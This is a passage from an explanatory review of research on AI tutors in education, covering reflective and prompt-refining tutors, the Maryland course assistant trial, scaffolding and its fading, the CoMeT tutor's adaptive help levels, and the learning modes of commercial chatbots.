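Brender and colleagues wanted to know which kind of tutor would best prepare students to use an ordinary chatbot well. They built two GPT-5 tutors for a master's course in mobile robotics at EPFL. The reflective tutor answered every request with open questions and did not give solutions. The prompt-refining tutor first assessed the request. If it was vague, or asked for a solution without showing any of the student's own thinking, the tutor explained what was wrong with it and offered two better versions before helping.

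Students used one of the tutors, chosen at random, in three lab sessions over six weeks. Each session had a test before and after 75 minutes of programming. In the first session, students with the reflective tutor did considerably worse at the programming, by 0.8 standard deviations, but the difference was gone by the second session.

In the third session, which 66 students attended, those with the reflective tutor gained 0.72 standard deviations more between the two tests than the other group. But they had started that session 0.52 behind, so they finished only about 0.2 ahead. Part of their gain may have been a return to normal after a poor first test. The two groups did not write noticeably different requests to their tutors.

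After the six weeks of tutoring, students worked in teams on a three-week project and could use the course chatbot with no tutoring built in. Among the 52 who volunteered to use it, those who had had the reflective tutor were more likely to ask for explanations and concepts, not just code, than those who had had the prompt-refining tutor, even though that tutor had explicitly taught its students to ask this way. If the finding holds up, being asked good questions improved students' own questions more than having their questions corrected did.

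There are several reasons to doubt it. The volunteers had chosen to use the chatbot, so the original random groups were no longer intact. The closest thing to an unaided test in the project phase was a 45-minute oral exam in which experts judged students' understanding. But the experts gave each team of four a single score, and a team could include students who had used different tutors or neither. The study also had no group that did the labs without a tutor. And as in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, the AI was still available, so the study provides little evidence of how these students would manage a robot on their own.

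A trial by Kinder and colleagues avoids that last problem and is close to the care worker's situation. According to Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 269 trainee teachers in Germany wrote about whether a fictional teacher had judged a student correctly. Half got feedback from GPT-4 on what they had written, and half read a fixed explanation by an expert. They then wrote about a new case. Those who had received GPT-4's feedback justified their views somewhat better, but they weren't right more often. The effect was small, and the second case followed soon after the first. Still, the trial suggests that feedback on one piece of reasoning can improve the next without the AI writing any of it.

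### Achievement and autonomy in school physics

Most of these studies measured what people produced. In two five-week experiments with 387 high school physics students, Dai and colleagues also measured autonomy, which they define as the ability to take charge of one's own learning.

In the first experiment, 121 students had to use an AI system that recommended work to each of them. Weak students who got AI-written hints improved their physics by 0.67 standard deviations. Strong students gained nothing in physics, and their self-regulated learning fell by 0.48. In the second experiment, with 266 students, the AI helped only when students asked. Strong students improved in physics by 0.38 with no loss of autonomy, but weak students' autonomy fell by 0.38.

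A plausible explanation for this pattern is that strong students already choose their own work sensibly, so a system that chooses for them replaces something they do well. They lose nothing if they can decide when to ask for help. Weak students benefit from having someone else choose, but may not know when to stop asking. This explanation fits Grow's idea that suitable teaching depends on the learner's stage, and it would imply that no single setting suits everyone in a class.

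The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. The researchers divided 121 students by ability and type of support, so each group was small, and with so many groups and outcomes, some differences will be statistically significant by chance. Their measure of autonomy also includes students' beliefs about their rights and their relations with teachers and classmates, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a student became worse at planning or checking work. But the fall was largest, at 0.55, in the part of the measure that overlaps most with self-regulation, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The participants were also school students rather than adults, and the scores do not measure what they did after the AI was removed.

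### A course assistant that few students opened

The largest trial did not remove the AI support. In the autumn of 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant, built on GPT-4o, before offering it to the whole university. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added it to their courses. The trial included 2,379 students.

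In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with access to the AI tutor when they compared sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. The loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university as among other students.

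However, only about 15% of the students who had access to the assistant used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40% of those students opened it only once, and that such a large effect is hard to believe when so few used the tool. If the whole average loss of 0.29 standard deviations came from the 15% who used the assistant, they would have lost nearly two standard deviations each, enough to move a typical student to the bottom 3% of the class. That seems too large a loss to result from asking a chatbot for help when an assignment is due.

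The loss could have reached students in another way, for instance if professors with the assistant changed how they taught or answered fewer questions themselves. It could also have come from differences between the professors, since only 30 were randomised and each marks in their own way. The university's provost told Inside Higher Ed that the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has not yet made the assistant generally available.

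Even if the effect is real, we cannot infer much about dependence from it. Final grades do not cleanly measure unaided performance, because they usually combine exams with work done at home, and students in both groups had other AI tools. The trial also had no later period without the assistant. The assistant did little tutoring either. At the end of the term, only two professors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about AI feedback on reflection, except that a college offering such feedback cannot assume that students will use it.

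### Why the results differ

The studies that tested people after a change in their support differ in more than their results.

| Support | AI in the later task | Comparison group | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to improve peer comments | Withdrawn | Students who kept the prompts | Worse |
| Unrestricted chatbot for school maths | Withdrawn | Students who never had AI | Worse |
| Explanations of programming errors | Withdrawn | Students who never had them | No clear difference |
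| Chatbot and feedback on proofs | Not allowed in exam | Students still waiting for access | No clear difference |
| Planning steps before an AI draft | Still there | Workers with AI but no planning steps | Better |
| Reflective questions in robotics labs | Still there | Students with the prompt-refining tutor | More requests for understanding |

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Darvishi and colleagues found that peer reviewers who lost the prompts did worse than those who still had them, which would be true of almost any support that works. The programmers also did better with their explanations than they would have done without them, but Zhou and colleagues compared them with students who had never had any, so the same kind of drop appears as "no difference". If Darvishi and colleagues had included a group that never had prompts, they might also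 have found no difference.

The kind of help the AI gave also seems to matter. GPT Base gave solutions, which don't help with the next problem unless the student has worked out how they were reached. An explanation of a missing semicolon helps with little besides other missing semicolons. The planning steps, deciding what you want and then dividing up the work, were the same for any brief, so a person can reuse them after seeing them once.

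The peer reviewers are a counterexample, because the advice to be more specific and suggest an improvement applies to any comment, yet they did not keep following it once the AI support was removed. The difference may lie in who benefits. A worker who plans her request gets a better draft within a minute, whereas a student who adds detail to a peer comment spends longer on it and someone else gets the benefit. The students may have known what a good comment looked like but not bothered to write one. A care worker's reflection has something in common with both cases, since she makes the effort at the end of a shift and any benefit comes at a handover days later.

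The time between the end of support and the test also matters, though the studies cannot separate its effect from that of their other differences. Kewenig and colleagues tested people minutes after the planning steps were removed, while Darvishi and colleagues followed reviewers for four weeks. A habit might last an hour but fade over a month. The effect of the notes on AI use that Maier and colleagues tested might fade in the same way. However, Roll and colleagues' pupils still used hints more deliberately a month after the Help Tutor's comments ended, and the students in Yuan's writing course reported better self-regulation three weeks after their prompts stopped. Those programmes were longer and explained why a strategy was worth using, which the prompts to peer reviewers may not have done. In nearly all of these studies the support also stopped abruptly, and people might keep more of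 a habit if the support were withdrawn gradually.

Finally, the later tasks tested different things. Exams in maths and programming mostly test knowledge of those subjects, which a student can gain or lose without any change in how she monitors herself. The second brief tested planning with an AI at hand. Only the peer reviewers without prompts were in roughly the same position as the care worker in the corridor, with work to check and no reminder to check it. Her college could repeat that experiment with practice handovers if it kept one class that had never had the prompts and gave every class the same sheet of notes at the end.

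## Support that increases after failure and fades after success

In most of these studies, the support stayed the same for weeks and then stopped in a single day. A good human tutor adjusts it minute by minute. If the care worker can't explain why she forgot the tablets, her tutor asks an easier question, and when she starts to manage, the tutor gives less help. Long before chatbots existed, researchers had a rule for this, which was to increase support after a failure and reduce it after a success.

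### The contingent shift rule

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid they could not have built alone. Wood's 2002 keynote address, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, divided the help a tutor can give into five levels.

| Level | Help | Example with the pyramid |
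|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general remark | Telling the child to have a go |
| 2 | A specific suggestion | Suggesting that she look for the next biggest blocks |
| 3 | A suggestion with a gesture | Pointing to the blocks as well |
| 4 | A choice | Asking whether it is this block or that one |
| 5 | A demonstration | Putting the block in place while she watches |

Under the contingent shift rule, a child who fails with one level of help immediately gets more, and a child who succeeds gets less the next time. If she can't find the right blocks after a suggestion, the tutor points to them. If she then succeeds, the tutor might offer only a general remark at the next step. Wood thought of each piece of help as a hypothesis about how much the learner needs.

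The early evidence for the rule came from watching tutors. According to VanLehn and colleagues (2007), Wood and Middleton found in 1975 that children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to continue. Three tutors mainly showed the child how to build the whole puzzle and then asked her to copy them, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But it may be easier to give the right amount of help to a child who is already learning quickly. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick calls the 1976 paper descriptive and writes that few people questioned the idea's foundations until recently.

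Wood thought about 20 studies supported contingent tutoring fairly well, but admitted that it is rare in everyday life. A tutor has to remember how much help worked last time, see the task from the learner's point of view, and resist doing the task for the learner. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also cites a classroom study in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when students got help infrequently.

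Deciding when to step in is even harder. Wood found that commercial tutoring software waited for a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts before helping. He could not say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle, so his own software left children to ask for help. But research on help-seeking suggests that children who know less are also less likely to ask, so this approach may work worst for those who need the most help. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI, and suggests that educators should focus less on withdrawing the AI and more on teaching students to regulate how they use it.

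Researchers who build tutoring software call the problem of deciding how much help to give the assistance dilemma. A tutor that gives too much help does the work the learner was supposed to practise, while one that gives too little leaves her stuck. No single balance suits every learner and task. Under the contingent shift rule, the tutor doesn't have to choose a balance in advance, but the rule works only if the tutor can tell whether the learner has succeeded.

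### Support meant to fade and tools meant to stay

Some support should stay, such as the statistical software that scientists use throughout their careers. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argued that support must fade to count as a scaffold. When it stays, the person and the tool accomplish the task together, which he called distributed intelligence.

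Pea suggested deciding which kind of support a tool should be by weighing the risk of losing it against the effort of learning to work without it. The care worker will have her printed handover sheet at every handover, so her college has no reason to take it away. But the chatbot that reminds her to look at the sheet won't be in the corridor, so she needs to learn to remind herself.

Her employer could change this by giving nurses a device that displays the reminder. Pea expected constant internet access to make people less concerned with fading, and he called the insistence on fading "somewhat Puritanical". If the device were reliable, the college could spend its time on something else. But someone would still have to notice when the reminder left something out, and a nurse who had never learned to check a handover herself would be poorly prepared to do so.

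Pea also worried that permanent support could hide a lack of understanding. Some science software made students label each statement as an observation or an interpretation. He asked whether they would make the distinction without the software, or were only following its menus. The four articles he was discussing reported no evidence on this. *Tools for Scaffolding Students in a Complex Learning Environment* similarly criticized developers for adopting the word "scaffolding" while neglecting diagnosis and fading.

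### Experiments on fading

*Expertise reversal effects in writing-to-learn* (Nückles, Hübner and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment closest to the care worker's weekly reflections. Students kept learning journals for a term, writing regularly about what they had been learning. One group got prompts to organise the material and monitor their understanding, while another wrote without prompts.

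In the first half of the term, students who received prompts used more learning strategies in their journals and learned more than students who didn't. By the end, the prompted students were using fewer strategies than before and had lost their advantage in learning, while the unprompted students had begun to use some strategies more often on their own.

A second experiment compared permanent prompts with prompts that faded as students showed they could manage. Over the term, students whose prompts faded used increasingly more strategies for working with the material, while students who kept all their prompts used increasingly fewer and had learned substantially less by the end.

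This is some of the best evidence that reflective prompts can become harmful if they continue too long. Nückles and colleagues explain it as an expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits novices hinders people who know more. The students may also have become bored and answered carelessly, as de Jong fears will happen with AI prompts. The harm does not look like ordinary dependence, because the students with permanent prompts still had them when they fell behind.

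Across many experiments, however, fading has made little difference. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and maths. Software scaffolds improved learning by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The effect did not vary with whether the support changed over time, or with what the changes were based on.

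That null result is a serious objection to the idea that all good support must fade. But it comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which varied in subject, students and software. The experiments measured what students knew and could do, not whether they planned and checked their work without being told to. If fading mainly helps students take over regulating their own work, those measures could miss the benefit.

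*Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* treats transferring responsibility to the student as the goal of scaffolding, and fading as just one way to promote it. A student can take over a task while the prompts are still on the screen, by doing each step before she reads the prompt for it. But if the software removes the prompts on schedule in week four, and she never understood what they were for, she will stop reflecting instead of taking over the task.

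### How the CoMeT tutor adjusts its help

Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, an AI tutor that helps people write short Python programs and increases or reduces its help. It first divides each task into decision points, the decisions that the program depends on, using a list the researchers wrote in advance. For a program that calculates a price, one decision might be whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount.

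The learner has to plan the program in words before the code editor unlocks. When she gets stuck on a decision or asks CoMeT to make it for her, the tutor works through these levels:

1. It names the decision and points to where she can find the answer.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint.
3. It works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks her to apply the reasoning to her own.
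4. It gives its own answer to that one decision, explains the choice, and moves on.

Hou and colleagues call the last step a concession. Before it, the learner has had three chances to decide for herself. The rule for moving between levels is:

- next level = 1, if the learner used the last help
- next level = current level + 1, if CoMeT gave help and she did not use it
- next level = current level, otherwise

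The last line covers questions that CoMeT can simply answer, such as how to write a particular command, and these don't bring her closer to a concession. Telling CoMeT to write the program counts as another round, so she can't get back to level 1 by changing how she asks.

CoMeT keeps a separate record of which decisions the student has settled. If she responds usefully to a hint but has not quite decided, the help can drop to level 1 while the decision stays open. CoMeT always returns to level 1 after success, which is a faster reduction than Wood proposed, since he would have tried level 1 or 2 after success at level 3.

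Judging whether the student has used the help is difficult. CoMeT first compares her writing with patterns that the researchers prepared for each decision. If the comparison is inconclusive, Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI model behind the tutor, gives a one-word judgement. If that is unclear too, CoMeT treats a long message as a sign of engagement. A long message on the wrong subject can therefore reduce the help she gets.

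### The rule applied to the care worker's reflection

A similar tutor could help the care worker with her draft reflection. It would leave her to decide which cause of the mistake was in her control and what she will do differently. In this invented example, she needs a lot of help with the cause and less with the plan.

| Turn | What she has just written | Did she use the last help? | Support level | What the tutor does next |
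|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A draft that blames the late day staff and promises more care | No help yet | 1 | Asks which cause was in her control and points her to the handover sheet |
| 2 | That the day staff really were very late | No | 2 | Asks where she was looking when she reached the man's line |
| 3 | A request for the tutor to write the paragraph | No | 3 | Describes a cook in a noisy kitchen who put the recipe away and forgot the salt, then asks what the recipe was in her case |
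| 4 | That she looked up from the sheet and lost her place | Yes | 1 | Moves to the plan and asks what "more careful" will mean |
| 5 | A question about the word limit | Not applicable | 1 | Answers the question and leaves the plan to her |
| 6 | That she will pay more attention | No | 2 | Asks how she could keep her place if someone interrupts |
| 7 | That she will keep a finger on the line | Yes | 1 | Has no decisions left to ask about |

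If she had still been stuck after the example of the cook, the rule would have required the tutor to name the cause for her. That works for a program, where the tutor can choose a sensible option and test it, but the tutor could only guess at what happened in the handover. It would do better to offer a few possible causes and ask which, if any, matches what she remembers. This is close to Wood's fourth level.

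The example also shows that CoMeT's support never fades completely, because even at the lowest level the tutor asks a question that cues the student to reflect. To fade that cue too, the tutor needs a level 0, at which it says nothing until she says she has finished reflecting. It could start there on her next reflection and go back to level 1 only if she leaves out the cause or the plan.

### How learners responded to CoMeT

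Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors running on the same model: one that answered questions and wrote code whenever the learner asked, and one that only asked questions and never made them easier. Learners using CoMeT or the question-only tutor could get the answer by saying they were giving up, or after a set number of rounds of support.

The 131 participants were adults, but all except four were aged 18 to 26. Each used all three tutors, one per programming task, in an order that the researchers varied.

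| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner asked the tutor to write something | 51% of sessions | 24% | 50% |
| Average lines of code written by the tutor | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Tutor gave up the full answer | 60% of sessions | 16% | 6% |

Learners reported significantly more effort with CoMeT than with the tutor that answered on request, and about as much as with the question-only tutor. They rated CoMeT 0.29 points less frustrating than the question-only tutor, but when they had to name the most frustrating of the three, 40 people chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor.

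CoMeT gave the full answer in about one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. For these two tutors, Hou and colleagues counted only sessions in which the learner gave up or reached the limit on rounds, so learners did not necessarily write the whole program themselves in the other sessions. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the tutor that answered on request, but it did so after working through the decisions with the learner. It could also reveal the answer to one decision at a time, so fewer learners had to give up to get help. The result is good evidence that CoMeT's learners gave up or ran out of rounds less often, but it is little evidence of how much of the work they did.

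Hou and colleagues see this as a strength. They argue that a tutor can do much of the work without harming learning if the learner still has to make the important decisions. For the care worker, that would mean letting the AI tidy her sentences once she has worked out the cause and the plan. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Nobody had to write a program without a tutor afterwards, so the results cannot show whether CoMeT's users learned more or became better at regulating their work. The analysis also left out 31 of the 162 people who began. Most of those 31 completed no task, and some may have quit because they were frustrated.

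Hou and colleagues also looked at 515 occasions when CoMeT reduced its help. Only 282 of these came after the learner answered its question. In many other cases, the learner had corrected the plan or program without replying. The researchers judged whether reducing the help had been safe by checking how often CoMeT later had to concede a decision that was still open.

| What the learner had written | Open decisions CoMeT later conceded |
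|---|---|
| An explanation of the decision | 30% |
| A pasted plan or program | 26% |
| A claim to be fine or finished | 20% |
| Something about a different decision | 65% |

They conclude that a tutor should check whether a message addresses the decision in question, not how much it contains. That is a sensible improvement on counting words, although the 65% comes from only 20 open decisions. The low figure for learners who said they were fine is less reassuring than it looks, because CoMeT concedes only after further rounds of help. A learner who says she is fine and stops responding may never reach a concession, whether or not she understands.

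### The cost of withholding help

A tutor that withholds answers can teach only the students who keep using it. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 885 students in an introductory programming course during a three-problem lab exercise. An AI assistant explained ideas but would not provide code. After starting a chat, students could turn off this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button.

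Half of the students never pressed the button, 18% used it on one problem, 18% on two and 14% on all three. Students who used it on all three averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Because students chose whether to use it, this difference probably has more to do with who was struggling than with any effect of the button.

Some students used the AI because they were stuck or had started the lab too late. Others had already solved the problem and wanted to compare their solution with the AI's, which could be useful self-evaluation. A few admitted to laziness, including one who asked the teachers not to give students "the option to be lazy".

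The assistant in this study did give explanations, although Hou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that students leave a tutor that only asks questions. Unusually, the researchers had not given the assistant the text of the problem, because they wanted students to practise describing it. The "See Solution" button did send the problem to the AI, so students may have pressed it to get help from an assistant that had the text. They were also allowed to use the button and lost no marks for doing so. The study shows that many students will take an answer that is one click away, but not how many would leave a tutor that had the problem text to find one.

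Hou and colleagues cite a study of school pupils who did the minimum with an AI that only asked questions, and eventually refused to use it. In another study, students rated a questioning tutor less helpful than direct help and learned no more from it. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them rely on the AI more. Such students may not know enough to answer when the tutor replies with another question.

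A tutor can hold back the solution and still give students useful information. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) compared three AI tutors' replies to students who were stuck. An ordinary tutor gave a direct answer 51% of the time. A tutor that could not give answers asked a question every time, with very little variety. A guided tutor gave direct answers in 19% of replies and adapted to the kind of difficulty. For example, when a student misunderstood atomic mass, it explained that the figure was a weighted average and then asked a question. This probably helps a student who has the wrong idea more than being told to think again.

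### Learning modes in commercial chatbots

Like ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini and Claude have modes that hold back answers. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Gemini's guided learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding with short prompts. Maier and colleagues similarly describe Claude's learning mode as emphasising guiding questions and support for the student's reasoning.

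These modes did not always work as described. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of test conversations with all three, which then ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The modes often gave answers away, asked multiple-choice questions instead of open ones, and handled confusion poorly. The tests were not systematic, and all three companies have since released much stronger models, so the modes may now work better.

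Like OpenAI's announcement of study mode, these descriptions mention no plan for reducing support as a student improves. A mode might give fewer hints later in a conversation if the student is coping, but that is different from tracking how much help she needed in September and giving her less in November. Switching the mode off is a poor substitute for fading because it removes all the guidance at once and makes direct answers easier to get. She may also be more likely to switch it off when she is tired than when she is ready to work without it.

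### What educators and designers can do

An educator can begin by deciding which parts of a task the student must eventually do alone, because that determines which support should fade. For the care worker, these parts include noticing that a handover needs checking and finding out why something went wrong. The printed sheet and help with spelling can stay. This first step is based on Pea's argument rather than on an experiment.

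Beginners can start with a worked example and fairly directive prompts. In the experiment by Neshaei and colleagues, worked examples helped people include more of the steps of reflection. Yuan's results suggest that prompts should also explain why a strategy is useful. The journal experiments by Nückles and colleagues support withdrawing the prompts as the student starts to use the strategies without them. A teacher can do this without special software by setting fewer questions as the answers improve.

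Once students know enough to make an attempt, they should make it before the AI comments. In Wong and Qiu's study, students who thought before using AI were more creative when they later worked without it. Choi and colleagues found that students were more willing to reflect before a hint than after one.

Designers should give students a way to move on when they are stuck. CoMeT's concessions are a promising model because a student can get help with one decision and still make the others. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an assistant might release a solution after a student has been stuck for a long time. Designers should also give the assistant the assignment itself, so that students don't turn to another chatbot just to be understood. An assistant that gives answers on request could also show students notes on how they have been using it. Such notes modestly reduced requests for answers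 in the experiment by Maier and colleagues.

Teachers can make some of the adjustments that software makes badly. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a programming class where instructors could change how much help the AI gave. They started everyone on hints, allowed more direct help when nobody had finished the task after ten minutes, and returned to hints for the next task. They also changed the setting for 22 individual students, silencing the AI for one who kept asking for answers, and helped five students in person. The paper does not show that students learned more. A teacher also could not watch an evening class of adults this closely while they study at home, but she could look at their last few drafts and change the setting once a week.

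Finally, the cue to reflect has to fade too, and someone has to check that the student still reflects without it. Darvishi and colleagues found out how much students relied on prompts only by taking the prompts away. The care worker's college could set an occasional practice handover with no AI and no mention of mistakes. If she checks the sheet without a reminder, her prompts can stay off. If she misses a change in medication, the prompts can come back for the next few handovers, and the college can try removing them again later.
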